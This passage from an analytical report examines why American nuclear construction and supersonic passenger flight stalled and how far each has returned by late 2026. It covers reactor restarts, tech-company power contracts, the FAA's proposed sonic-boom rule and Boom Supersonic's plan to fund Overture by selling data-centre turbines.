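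AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, attributes the stall mainly to regulation. Heninger reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. He calls the result almost "a de facto moratorium". He estimates that under better rules, nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. Moving a fifth of American generation, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear power would then save $16 billion a year. But he expects almost no direct saving compared with natural gas.

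His colleague Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. That seems much too high, because it attributes almost the whole increase to regulation. The St. Lucie reactors and the 61-item breakdown suggest that regulation was one large cause among several.

It is also unclear whether anyone intended the rules to stop construction. Heninger thinks the regulator may have had little incentive to get plants built, or that opponents may have used safety rules to slow nuclear power down. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) attributes the 1970s push for stricter rules to new civic groups and ambitious politicians, who broke up an alliance of utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a congressional committee. These groups and politicians restrained how utilities built reactors,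 but they could have wanted safer plants without wanting to stop construction. California's intention was clearer. In 1976 it effectively imposed a moratorium on new reactor sites until the problems of reprocessing fuel and disposing of nuclear waste were resolved.

### Cheap gas and later closures

Cheap gas helps to explain why reactor construction took so long to resume, but not the collapse of the 1970s. As late as 1983, the federal statistics agency thought that finishing some of the cancelled reactors could save money by replacing plants that burned oil and gas. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, no company began building a reactor in the United States between 1977 and 2013, largely because gas looked cheaper for much of that time and earlier reactors had fallen so far behind schedule.

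The electricity market had also changed. A 1978 law opened the way for independent companies to compete with utilities in generating power. In competitive markets, investors bore the cost overruns that utilities had previously been able to pass on to customers. This made a project that might take twelve years and double in price much less attractive, even without further changes to safety rules.

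The two projects that finally went ahead did little to reassure investors. The expected cost of two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020, and the owners of the V.C. Summer project in South Carolina gave up in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews on these projects installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

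Cheap gas also helped close working plants. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart under the name Crane, shut in September 2019, although its licence lasted until 2034. Physics Today lists very low gas prices and weak growth in demand among the reasons for American closures.

### Countries that chose to stop

Italy is the clearest case of deliberate restraint. In 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted on three technical questions about nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each. Italy had shut all four of its nuclear plants by 1990. According to Heninger, the government elected in 2008 called the closures a terrible mistake and began planning new reactors. In a 2011 referendum held after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, 94% of voters rejected that plan.

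Germany stopped building reactors and stopped operating them for different reasons. No new construction began after 1982, which Heninger attributes to regulations that raised costs, though less severely than in the United States. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens later decided to phase out the existing reactors slowly. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, then changed course after Fukushima in 2011 and set a deadline of 2022. The last reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half the reactors added $1.6 billion a year to the cost of running the electricity system, before counting any effects on health or climate, so the closures were a political choice and not a way to save money. The 2011 decision came too late to explain why no one had started building a reactor in Germany since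 1982.

Heninger lists Germany, Taiwan, Spain, Belgium and Switzerland as phasing out nuclear power in 2023. Governments chose these phase-outs, so they are better examples of restraint than the American closures.

The causes of the American stall are much harder to separate. Even if the safety rules had stayed as they were in 1970, utilities with 35% more capacity than peak demand would have had little reason to order reactors in 1975. Regulation probably mattered more after that, when it made half-built plants slower and more expensive to finish and discouraged investors from trying again. Once gas became cheap, new reactors would have struggled to compete even at the lower costs Heninger thinks possible. Restraint therefore probably explains a minority of the fall in orders and a larger share of the cancellations after 1979. Citing the whole American gap as proof of what regulators can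 stop overstates their effect, because the gap includes many years in which utilities would have built few reactors anyway.

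## How much nuclear power has come back

At the end of November 2026, none of the three American reactors being prepared for restart had resumed producing electricity. Owners and governments had completed many of the earlier steps, including new laws, loans, contracts and, at Palisades, a full load of fuel. Japan has gone further and restarted about a quarter of its old reactors. But much of the nuclear capacity in recent announcements is from plants that never closed or have not been built.

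### The three American restarts

| Plant | Capacity | Closed | Old licence ran to | Main customers | Planned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | May 2022 | 2031 | Rural electricity cooperatives | By March 2027 |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2019 | 2034 | Microsoft | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | Just over 600 MW | August 2020 | 2034 | Google | Early 2029 |

Palisades is the closest to generating power. Holtec first hoped to restart it by the end of 2025, but when the company began loading fuel on 31 August 2026, it was aiming for early 2027 (Symonds, 2026, *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor*). Holtec stopped work in September after a fuel assembly, a long bundle of rods that hold the uranium, tilted after the loading machine had released it. In October, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed to let Holtec retrieve the assembly, despite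 the commission's findings about the safety of the plant's work environment (Combs, 2026, *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*). Engineers designed and built a machine for the job in two weeks.

*Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (Carmody and Smith, 2026) reported that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited the plant at the end of October and said it might restart within a month. On 30 November the reactor was still in cold shutdown, and World Nuclear News reported that Holtec had yet to finish testing the control and safety systems. A delay of a few weeks matters little for a plant that Holtec expects to run for at least 30 more years, but the contracts to sell its power require it to be in service by March 2027.

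Crane is further behind. The NRC has finished its environmental review, but Crane's owner, Constellation, still needs the regulator to approve an exemption and three licence changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation says the work is ahead of schedule. The plant also needed grid connection rights to deliver its power, and in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission let Constellation transfer 760 MW of them from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

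Duane Arnold, the smallest of the three plants, is scheduled to restart last. Its owner had planned to close it in October 2020, but a windstorm damaged it that August and it has not reopened since.

The owners closed these plants mostly for commercial reasons. McDermott (2026), in the Associated Press article *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*, reports that Crane's former owner said it was losing money and that Pennsylvania lawmakers had refused a subsidy. Replacing Iowa's Duane Arnold plant with wind and other cheaper sources was forecast to save $300 million. According to the same article, Entergy closed Palisades when it left the wholesale electricity market, but it kept running reactors in southern states where regulators let utilities recover their costs from customers.

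Several reactors have restarted after very long outages, but none is known to have restarted after decommissioning had begun. Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama shut in 1985 and restarted in 2007. Armenia shut both reactors at its only nuclear plant after the 1988 earthquake and restarted one of them in 1995, during a severe energy shortage. The owners of such reactors had usually kept the licence and most of the equipment. Holtec was lucky that none of the dismantling it had done at Palisades was irreversible. What the owner did to a reactor while it was shut is therefore a better guide to its chances of restarting than how many years it stood idle.

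Restarting an old plant also raises a safety question. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes the nuclear industry, told McDermott that most American plants were designed for the natural disasters of the 1970s and 1980s, and that climate change is making extreme weather worse. He thinks the owners could make the three plants safe but aren't spending enough to do it.

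### How a data-centre contract makes a restart pay

Most of a nuclear plant's costs are fixed. The owner has to pay operators, guards and maintenance crews regardless of the price of electricity, and saves little on fuel by running the plant less. In a competitive market, gas plants often set that price, so a few years of cheap gas can make a reactor unprofitable even if it works well.

A power purchase agreement removes much of that risk. The buyer promises to buy power on agreed terms for a long period, and the owner can borrow against that promise. According to McDermott, Microsoft and Google will pay a premium for carbon-free power from Crane and Duane Arnold.

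Constellation expects to spend $1.6 billion on restarting Crane. Some rough arithmetic shows how much extra the electricity would have to earn to repay that. If the restart costs I, the interest rate is r and the owner repays over n years while selling Q megawatt-hours a year, then each megawatt-hour has to contribute:

I × r / (Q × (1 − (1 + r)^−n))

An 835 MW plant running 90% of the time produces about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year. The contribution needed, on top of the cost of running the plant, is then:

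| Interest rate | Repaid over 7 years | Repaid over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $42 per MWh | $20 per MWh |
| 8% | $47 per MWh | $25 per MWh |

A restart in 2027 would come about seven years before April 2034, when Crane's old licence would have expired. The Microsoft contract runs for twenty years, so it makes the restart much easier to finance only if the NRC also extends the licence. Constellation has said it will seek an extension to 2054.

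Lowering the interest rate from 8% to 5% saves about $5 per megawatt-hour, while having 20 years to repay instead of seven saves $22. This gives some support to Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who told McDermott that demand is so strong that these companies don't need federal money. The government is lending Constellation $1 billion for Crane anyway. Spencer's argument is weaker for Palisades, which has no technology company as a customer. Holtec decided to reopen the plant after Michigan officials encouraged it to and offered state funding. The company also has a $1.5 billion federal loan. So the Palisades restart is partly a political choice, as some closures in other countries were.

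### What the technology companies have bought

Restarts are a small part of the nuclear power that technology companies have agreed to buy. Many of their contracts are with plants that are already running, and some of these pay for uprates, which increase a reactor's output with better turbines, steam generators and control systems. These are the main deals since 2024:

| Type | Buyer and supplier | Capacity | Status |
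|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Microsoft, Crane (2024) | 835 MW | Planned for 2027 |
| Restart | Google, Duane Arnold (2025) | Just over 600 MW | Planned for early 2029 |
| Existing plant | Amazon, Susquehanna in Pennsylvania (2025) | 1,920 MW | Plant running |
| Existing plant | Meta, Clinton in Illinois (2025) | 1,121 MW | Plant running; contract starts in 2027 |
| Existing plants | Meta, Vistra's plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania (2026) | 2,176 MW, plus 433 MW of uprates | Plants running; uprates to come |
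| Existing plants | Google, Constellation's plants in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest (2026) | 2,700 MW, plus 890 MW of uprates | Plants running; uprates due from 2028 to 2032 |
| Existing plant | Amazon, Calvert Cliffs in Maryland (2026) | 690 MW contract; 190 MW uprate | Plant running; uprate due from 2030 to 2032 |
| New small reactors | Google, Kairos Power (2024) | Up to 500 MW by 2035 | None supplying Google |
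| New small reactors | Amazon, X-energy (2024) | Goal of 5,000 MW by 2039 | None supplying Amazon |
| New small reactors | Meta, Oklo and TerraPower (2026) | Up to 4,000 MW by 2035 | None supplying Meta |

The contracts cover about 8.5 gigawatts (GW) from plants that were already running, 1.4 GW from restarts and 1.5 GW from uprates. Another 9.5 GW would come from new reactors if the developers build all of them, which is a large assumption. Most of this capacity either already existed or may never be built, so the combined total overstates how much nuclear power has come back.

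Google's deal with Constellation will add 890 MW, about as much as a large new reactor, with the first uprate due by 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). But Google is also buying three times as much from plants that already supply the grid. When a new data centre uses that power, other generators have to produce more to meet everyone else's demand. Google's own count excludes this existing output. Corio (2026), in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, puts the company's contribution at just over 1.5 GW of new capacity, including uprates and Duane Arnold.

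Contracts with working plants can also help keep them from closing. Without licence renewals, the two reactors at Calvert Cliffs would shut in 2034 and 2036, and Constellation says Amazon's 20-year commitment will help it renew the licences for another two decades, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). Keeping both open would preserve 1,790 MW, more than Crane and Duane Arnold will supply together. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, Oracle has instead offered to cover about $300 million of rising energy costs if the state's regulator agrees.

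### New reactors and the skills lost before Vogtle

To bring back nuclear power on a larger scale, companies will have to build new reactors. In the last American attempt, Georgia Power and its partners expected to finish two reactors at the Vogtle plant in 2016 and 2017 for about $14 billion. The reactors entered service seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost about $35 billion.

That is nearly $16,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Constellation's estimate for restarting Crane works out to about $1,900 per kilowatt, and its planned investment in the Google uprates to about $4,800. The three figures don't include quite the same things, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. It explains why investors have started with old plants.

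Lost skills explain part of Vogtle's cost. Companies had started building almost no reactors in the United States for more than three decades, so many of the people who knew how to manage such a project had retired. Early on, workers installed steel reinforcement that did not match the approved design and had to correct it. A factory in Louisiana delivered large sections of the plant late and with defects. The reactor vessels came from South Korea because no American company could still make forgings of that size. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors and was managing construction, went bankrupt in 2017.

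The design was also new, and builders had not finished all of its details when work began. China had a large and active nuclear workforce, but the four reactors of the same type that it started in 2009 and 2010 were also finished years late, in 2018 and 2019. So the long American gap in construction doesn't explain all of Vogtle's overrun. The comparison suggests that even experienced builders struggle the first time they build a new design, and that inexperience made Vogtle's problems worse.

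Some of the skill came back during construction, and Vogtle's second reactor cost less than its first. But the owners had no third reactor to build, and many workers took other jobs. Bechtel, which took over construction at Vogtle and finished it, was stepping away from a project by the reactor developer TerraPower in September 2026, according to a World Nuclear News headline. Developers of small reactors hope to avoid losing skills this way by making more of each plant in a factory, where the same workers could repeat the same tasks. They will need a long run of orders to find out whether that works.

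Restarts and uprates preserve some skills, particularly in operating and repairing reactors. Constellation says its work for Google will create about 7,200 construction jobs. A company that replaces a turbine gains useful experience, but it doesn't learn how to pour the foundations of a new plant or coordinate the thousands of people building one.

### Governments that changed their minds

In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. They set goals of raising American capacity from about 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050 and having ten large reactors under construction by 2030, and they require the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Meeting the 2050 goal would require adding about 12.5 GW a year from now on, or eleven reactors the size of Vogtle's. The Energy Department's nearer target, 5 GW from uprates and restarts by 2030, is much more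 realistic. Corio expects Google's agreements to supply nearly a quarter of that 5 GW.

In June 2025, the World Bank's board agreed to let it finance nuclear power again. Its only previous loan for a nuclear plant went to Italy in 1959. The decision may help poorer countries borrow for reactors, but they would still have to find a builder, train a regulator and wait for construction.

Belgium's parliament voted by a large majority to end the country's nuclear phase-out in May 2025, but by the end of the year Belgium was producing less nuclear power than before the vote. The repealed law, passed in 2003, had banned new reactors and set closing dates for the existing seven. Two more reactors closed in the autumn after the repeal, because their owner had long prepared to shut them and the government had not arranged to keep them open. That left only two of the seven, both with permission to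 run until 2035.

In Italy, where voters had rejected nuclear power twice, the Senate approved a return to it in September 2026, according to a World Nuclear News headline. Italy has no working reactors to restart, so even if the law is completed, the country would still have to build new ones.

Japan is the strongest example of a real return to nuclear power. It had 54 reactors before the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, and by September 2013 all of them were offline. A new regulator then reviewed each plant against stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power. The first reactor to pass restarted in August 2015, and 14 had restarted by the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which also owns the wrecked Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world.

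These reactors were in a better position than Palisades because their owners had kept them ready to run, but their return has still been slow and partial. Owners have decided to dismantle more than 20 of the original 54, and others are still waiting for approval from the regulator, a local government or a court. Nuclear power supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity before the disaster and less than a tenth in 2024.

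### What has stayed closed

Germany has not restarted any reactors. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, but the owners of the last three reactors have been dismantling them and say they have no interest in running them again. Demolition crews have already brought down the cooling towers at some of the older plants. A future government could change the law within months, but building replacements would take many years.

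Taiwan shut its last reactor on 17 May 2025, when its licence expired, in the same week that Belgium repealed its phase-out. Public opinion had turned by that August, at least among those who voted in a referendum on restarting the reactor. About three-quarters of them supported a restart if the regulator found it safe, but the proposal failed because the votes in favour fell short of the required quarter of the electorate.

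Most of the recent American closures also look permanent. Between 2013 and 2022, owners retired 13 reactors with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. The three planned restarts would bring back 2.25 GW, a little over a fifth of that. At several of the other sites, including San Onofre in California and Vermont Yankee, dismantling has gone too far for a restart to make sense. Owners could build new reactors on some of these sites and reuse the grid connections, but they would then face the costs and delays of new construction.

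### The share of electricity

The United States has 94 working reactors with a total capacity of about 97 GW. The three restarts would increase that capacity by 2.3%, which would help power data centres but barely change the country's total electricity supply.

Restraint and high costs stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding, but its existing plants became much more productive. Nuclear power supplied 19% of the country's electricity in 1990 and supplies nearly 20% today, with 18 fewer reactors. Owners achieved this mainly by running their reactors for more of the year, with shorter stops for refuelling and repairs, and by adding capacity through uprates.

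Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen by almost half, from a peak of about 17.5% in 1996 to about 9% in 2024. Reactors produced slightly more electricity in 2024 than in any earlier year, but total generation had more than doubled since 1996. Much of the new nuclear capacity is in China, where builders began another reactor at Taishan in November 2026, according to a World Nuclear News headline.

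The nuclear industry would have to produce nearly twice as much electricity as it does now to regain its 1996 share at the 2024 level of demand. If Palisades, Crane and Duane Arnold ran 90% of the time, they would together add about 18 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what the world's reactors already generate.

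## Supersonic passenger flight: the ban and the attempts to return

Supersonic airliners have made even less of a comeback than nuclear power. No airline has carried passengers faster than sound since 2003, and nobody has built an aircraft to replace Concorde. The American ban on supersonic flight over land does not seem to fully explain this. Several airlines gave up on Concorde before the ban took effect, and the company closest to building a successor won a large order while the ban was still in force.

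### How the United States came to ban the boom

An aircraft makes a sonic boom for as long as it flies faster than sound, not just at the moment it passes the sound barrier. As a rule of thumb, the strip of land where people hear the boom is one mile wide for every thousand feet of altitude. The boom from an airliner crossing the United States at 50,000 feet would therefore reach a strip about 50 miles wide and more than 2,000 miles long.

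In 1964 the US government tested whether people would get used to sonic booms. From February to July, military jets flew over Oklahoma City up to eight times a day and produced 1,253 booms, most of which raised the air pressure by one to two pounds per square foot. The authorities received roughly 15,000 complaints. Interviewers questioned nearly 3,000 adults three times. At first more than 90% thought they could live with eight booms a day, but by the end only 73% did. The booms grew stronger over the six months, so the drop doesn't prove that people became less tolerant of the same noise. On the other hand, the test included no booms at night.

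An American network of supersonic flights would have had millions of opponents if a quarter of the people under every route could not tolerate the noise, although supporters could point out that most residents had put up with it.

William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, began organising them in 1967. He started the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom and spent his evenings writing to congressmen, mayors and newspaper editors, according to Gourgey (2026), *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* He wanted to stop the US government's programme to develop a supersonic airliner, then the most expensive project in the history of US commercial aviation. Congress cut off its funding in March 1971, with the Senate voting 51 to 46. Besides objecting to the boom, opponents had argued that the aircraft would be a bad investment, would be too loud at airports and might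 damage the ozone layer.

The FAA proposed a ban on overland supersonic flight in 1970 and made it final in March 1973. It now attributes the ban to public backlash against its sonic boom tests. It had to extend the rule in 1978 because people on the coast were hearing booms from aircraft still over the ocean. Some of Concorde's shock waves travelled upwards, bent back down high in the atmosphere and reached New England as faint "secondary" booms.

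The ban exempted military aircraft, and the FAA could authorise civil research flights in isolated test areas. Engineers could therefore keep studying supersonic flight, although airlines could not use it over land.

### Whether the ban or the cost stopped Concorde

Airlines once held options to buy more than 70 Concordes. British Airways and Air France flew 14 between them, and no other airline bought one. Pan Am and TWA, two of the largest American airlines, gave up their options on 31 January 1973. That was two months before the FAA issued the final ban and almost nine months before the oil crisis. Pan Am complained that Concorde carried fewer people over shorter distances, and at a higher cost, than the new wide-body jets. But both airlines knew a ban was likely, so the prospect of one may still have influenced them.

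Concorde flew from London to New York in about three hours. It had about 100 seats and burned roughly three times as much fuel per seat as a Boeing 747. It had the range to cross the Atlantic but not most of the Pacific. It flew mostly over the ocean, where its sonic boom rarely disturbed anyone (Novak, 2026, *FAA Takes First Step to Scrap the Ban on Supersonic Flights*).

Those ocean routes are the best evidence that cost mattered more than the ban, because the American rule did not apply to most of them. Air France dropped its flights to Rio de Janeiro and Caracas in 1982 because they lost money. The Soviet Union had its own supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, and let it fly at full speed over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata. Aeroflot withdrew it from passenger service in 1978 after 55 flights. (The Tu-144 was also unreliable, so we can't learn much from it about what a better aircraft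 might have earned.)

The ban did make some routes pointless. In 1979 Braniff began flying Concordes between Washington and Dallas, but had to keep them just below the speed of sound. Passengers had little reason to pay extra for a cramped aircraft that saved them almost no time, and Braniff ended the service the following year.

The ban probably did more harm to the aircraft that might have followed Concorde than to Concorde itself. Manufacturers have to recover an airliner's development cost through sales. If development costs $8 billion, that adds $80 million to each aircraft when they sell 100 and about $27 million when they sell 300. Closing the routes across the United States made large sales less likely. Concorde's makers had planned a version that would use less fuel, but dropped it because they were selling so few of the original.

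Concorde's last years had little to do with the ban. A Concorde crashed outside Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. Flights resumed in November 2001, just after the September 11 attacks reduced demand for air travel. Air France and British Airways retired the fleet in 2003 as maintenance became more expensive and passengers fewer. High costs would probably have kept Concorde a small, luxury service even without the American ban. It is much harder to say whether a cheaper successor would have appeared by the 1990s if manufacturers could have sold it for flights between New York and Los Angeles.

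### Keeping the boom off the ground

Engineers have two main ways to deal with the sonic boom. One is Mach cutoff, which means flying just above the speed of sound so that the atmosphere bends the boom away before it reaches the ground. The other is to shape the aircraft so that the boom is softer.

Mach cutoff works because sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air. The air at an airliner's cruising altitude is very cold, often below −50 °C. As the aircraft's shock waves move down into warmer air, their lower parts speed up and the waves bend upwards. If the aircraft is flying slowly enough, the waves turn back before they reach the ground.

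To find the maximum speed, it helps to think of the shock waves as sweeping across the country at the same speed as the aircraft. They can reach the ground as a boom only if that speed is greater than the speed of sound at ground level. The speed of sound rises with the square root of the absolute temperature, T, which engineers measure in kelvin. In still air, the highest safe Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound around it) is therefore:

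M = √(T at the ground / T at the aircraft)

With air at −56.5 °C around the aircraft, the formula gives these limits:

| Temperature at the ground | Highest Mach number | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| −10 °C | 1.10 | 727 mph |
| 15 °C | 1.15 | 761 mph |
| 35 °C | 1.19 | 787 mph |

The limit applies to the aircraft's speed over the ground, so its advantage over an ordinary airliner depends on the wind. Suppose the airliner flies at 575 miles per hour relative to the air, and a supersonic aircraft using Mach cutoff can cover the ground at about 760 in either direction. In still air, the supersonic aircraft would be 32% faster. In a 100-mile-per-hour wind from the west, the airliner would cover the ground at 475 miles per hour going west and 675 going east, so the supersonic aircraft would be 60% faster going west but only 13% faster going east. Boom Supersonic (2025) advertises flights over land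 50% faster than today's jets, which in this simple model would require a headwind of about 70 miles per hour.

Boom Supersonic, which is developing an airliner called Overture, first flew its XB-1 test jet faster than sound in January 2025, reaching about Mach 1.12. The jet flew again on 10 February and demonstrated Mach cutoff, as the FAA acknowledges. In Mach cutoff, the atmosphere bends the sonic boom upward before it reaches the ground. NASA had already shown this effect with a fighter jet in its FaINT research project. Some energy still reaches the ground as a low rumble, which NASA found was about as loud as background street noise.

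The XB-1's flights confirmed that the physics works, but they were short and took place in a test area. An airline would have to do the same every day across thousands of miles, over mountains and through changing winds. It would need a weather forecast good enough to calculate the maximum speed for each part of the route, and a way to slow the aircraft if the forecast was wrong. Boom Supersonic and other manufacturers have told the FAA that new avionics may make this possible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it on a regular route.

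### Softening the boom

The shock waves from an ordinary supersonic aircraft merge into a boom because the stronger ones catch up with the weaker ones on the way down. If designers can keep the waves separate and about equally strong, the pressure rises more gradually, and people should hear a dull thump instead.

Richard Seebass and Albert George at Cornell worked out much of the theory of shaping aircraft to soften sonic booms around the time the United States was preparing its ban. NASA and its partners first showed that it worked in flight in 2003, when they fitted a fighter jet with a specially shaped nose. The X-59 takes the idea much further. Its thin nose makes up about a third of its almost 100-foot length, and its engine sits on top so that the body shields the ground from some of the shock waves. The pilot can't see forwards past the nose and relies on a camera and a screen.

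NASA designed the X-59 to cruise at Mach 1.4 and produce a thump of about 75 decibels of perceived loudness, compared with about 105 for Concorde. According to NASA (2026), the X-59 made its first supersonic flight in June 2026, has since exceeded its cruising speed, and by early October had flown six times in a single week. These flights do not show how much noise people will hear, or whether they will mind it.

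NASA plans to answer those questions in order. Engineers will first use microphones on the ground to check that the thump is as quiet as they predicted. The X-59 will then fly over several American communities while researchers survey the residents. Gourgey points out that NASA had not held any of these community tests by November 2026. NASA rehearsed the survey methods in 2018 at Galveston, Texas, using a diving fighter jet to imitate the thump.

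Even a good result from the X-59 might not carry over to larger aircraft. The X-59 weighs less than a tenth as much as Concorde did, and heavier aircraft make stronger booms. The FAA thinks more research is needed to determine whether a commercial aircraft could use the same design.

If shaping did work for an airliner, passengers would save considerably more time than with Mach cutoff. These are the approximate times for the 2,475 miles between New York and Los Angeles in still air, leaving out the extra time for climbing and descending:

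| Way of flying | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airliner | 575 mph | 4 h 20 min |
| Mach cutoff | 760 mph | 3 h 15 min |
| Shaped aircraft at Mach 1.4 | 925 mph | 2 h 40 min |
| Overture at its top speed of Mach 1.7 | 1,100 mph | 2 h 15 min |

Flying at Mach cutoff would save about half as much time as flying at Overture's full speed. Saving an hour may be worth paying for, but it is a much weaker selling point than halving the journey, as Concorde did across the Atlantic.

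### The proposed American rule

The legal return of supersonic passenger flight started before President Trump's order of June 2025. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to take the lead in writing national and international rules for civil supersonic aircraft. The agency proposed limits on take-off and landing noise in 2020, then focused on developing an international standard through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. An ICAO committee endorsed a standard in February 2025. Trump's order sped up the process by giving the FAA until 6 June 2027 to finish the noise standards.

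Under the rule the FAA proposed in summer 2026, the agency would set conditions for any operator that had shown it could keep within the limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot. The operator could then fly without asking permission for each route, which the existing system of special authorisations doesn't allow.

The new rule allows almost no boom. Concorde's was about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly 18 times the limit. The FAA derived the limit from NASA's FaINT flights and a 1980 study of Concorde's secondary booms in New England. It chose a level at which the ordinary boom had disappeared and only the low rumble or an inaudible secondary boom remained. The agency says it did this partly because it still lacks the data, as it did in 1973, to determine what level of boom people would tolerate.

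As a result, the rule would help companies that use Mach cutoff much more than those that shape their aircraft to soften the boom. A soft thump would remain illegal if it exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot, however few people objected to it. The FAA doesn't expect any manufacturer to apply for approval of a new airliner design on the basis of this rule alone, because it hasn't settled the noise limits for take-off and landing. The agency could quantify only one saving, about $2.4 million from processing fewer special authorisations.

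A second rule is supposed to settle the remaining questions, including how much noise an aircraft may make while cruising faster than sound. The FAA says it will consider what communities find acceptable, what is technically feasible and what is economically reasonable. It wants to finish both rules by mid-2027. But ICAO doesn't expect to complete its own standard for quieter booms until 2031, and NASA plans to keep testing the X-59 for the next few years. The FAA will therefore probably have to miss its deadline, keep the present limit for longer or choose a new one with little evidence from the people who would hear the noise.

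The FAA invited public comments on the proposal for 45 days, until the middle of August. One of the main objections, raised by Gourgey, is that the agency is moving to lift the ban before anyone has tested how communities respond to the new technology. The lack of testing matters less for Mach cutoff, since people should hear almost nothing, than for any later rule that allows a thump. The worry with Mach cutoff is reliability. If airlines made 300 such flights a day and misjudged the weather on 1% of them, three aircraft a day would send booms to the ground, each possibly across a strip many miles wide.

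People who want supersonic travel have the opposite complaint, that a rule this strict may not attract much investment. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, which would require the FAA to allow civil supersonic flight as long as no boom reaches the ground. The FAA has proposed something similar, but the difference matters to investors because a later administration could replace an FAA regulation itself, while it would need Congress to repeal a law.

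### Boom's orders and its own engine

United Airlines agreed in June 2021 to buy 15 Overture airliners from Boom Supersonic, weeks after Aerion had abandoned its supersonic business jet, AirInsight reported. The United States still banned supersonic flight over land, so the order must have depended mainly on ocean routes, which the ban never covered. Boom promised in *United Adding Supersonic Speeds with New Agreement to Buy Aircraft* that the first Overture would leave the factory in 2025, fly in 2026 and carry passengers by 2029. By December 2026 the company had missed the 2025 date and had no complete aircraft to fly that year.

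Boom Supersonic puts its order book at 130 aircraft. Most of these are options, which an airline can decline to use:

| Airline | Agreed purchases | Options |
|---|---|---|
| United Airlines | 15 | 35 |
| American Airlines | 20 | 40 |
| Japan Airlines | 0 | 20 |

Even the 35 agreed purchases depend on Overture meeting the airlines' requirements. The orders show that three large airlines are interested and wanted early places in the delivery queue, but the orders are weak evidence that the airlines expect to receive the aircraft.

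The established engine makers have been less interested. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and GE, Safran and Pratt & Whitney declined to take part, according to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. These companies know well what a new jet engine costs and how many they would need to sell, so their refusal suggests that the commercial case was poor, though the overland ban may have been one reason it was.

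Boom Supersonic then decided to build its own engine, called Symphony. On 21 November 2026 it fired a prototype of the engine's core for the first time. The core compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to turn a turbine. The company had tested the parts that do this separately, but never together. The core started on the second attempt and reached 6,500 revolutions per minute. Blake Scholl, who founded and runs the company, had put the chance of it working below 50%.

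The brief run of Boom Supersonic's prototype engine core is an achievement for a company that had never built a jet engine, but most of the work is still to come. Boom has to test the core further, develop the complete engine and get it certified for use on an aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). It plans to test a full engine in mid-2027, according to InternetUA.

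### Selling turbines to pay for an airliner

The company will sell this core to data centres before it sells it to airlines. It is putting the core into Superpower, a 42-megawatt gas turbine that generates electricity for AI data centres, and plans to deliver the first turbines in mid-2027. Its first customer, the data-centre developer Crusoe, has ordered 29. The demand for electricity that is helping to reopen nuclear plants is also helping to pay for a supersonic engine.

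Boom Supersonic's ground turbine and the engine for its Overture airliner will share more than 75% of their core parts, according to InternetUA. Boom says that running the turbines on the ground will produce data about the engine's reliability, and that the income will pay to certify and deliver Overture. In December 2025 the company announced $300 million in new investment and more than $1.25 billion in turbine orders.

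Scholl has estimated that developing Overture will cost $6 billion to $8 billion. If Boom Supersonic keeps a fifth of its turbine revenue as profit, its $1.25 billion in orders will bring in only $250 million, so the plan depends on selling far more turbines. The company wants to make over 4 gigawatts of them a year by 2030, or about 95 turbines. Crusoe would be paying $43 million per turbine if its order made up the whole $1.25 billion. At that price, 95 turbines would sell for about $4.1 billion a year and bring in around $800 million in profit at the same margin. Covering the cost of Overture would then take seven to ten years without further investment, though investors might well put up the rest sooner if the turbines sold that well.

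They might also prefer Boom Supersonic to keep making turbines. Data centre operators want electricity now, while airlines may not want many supersonic aircraft. A profitable turbine business would give the company the money to build Overture, but it would also give it a good reason to delay the aircraft.

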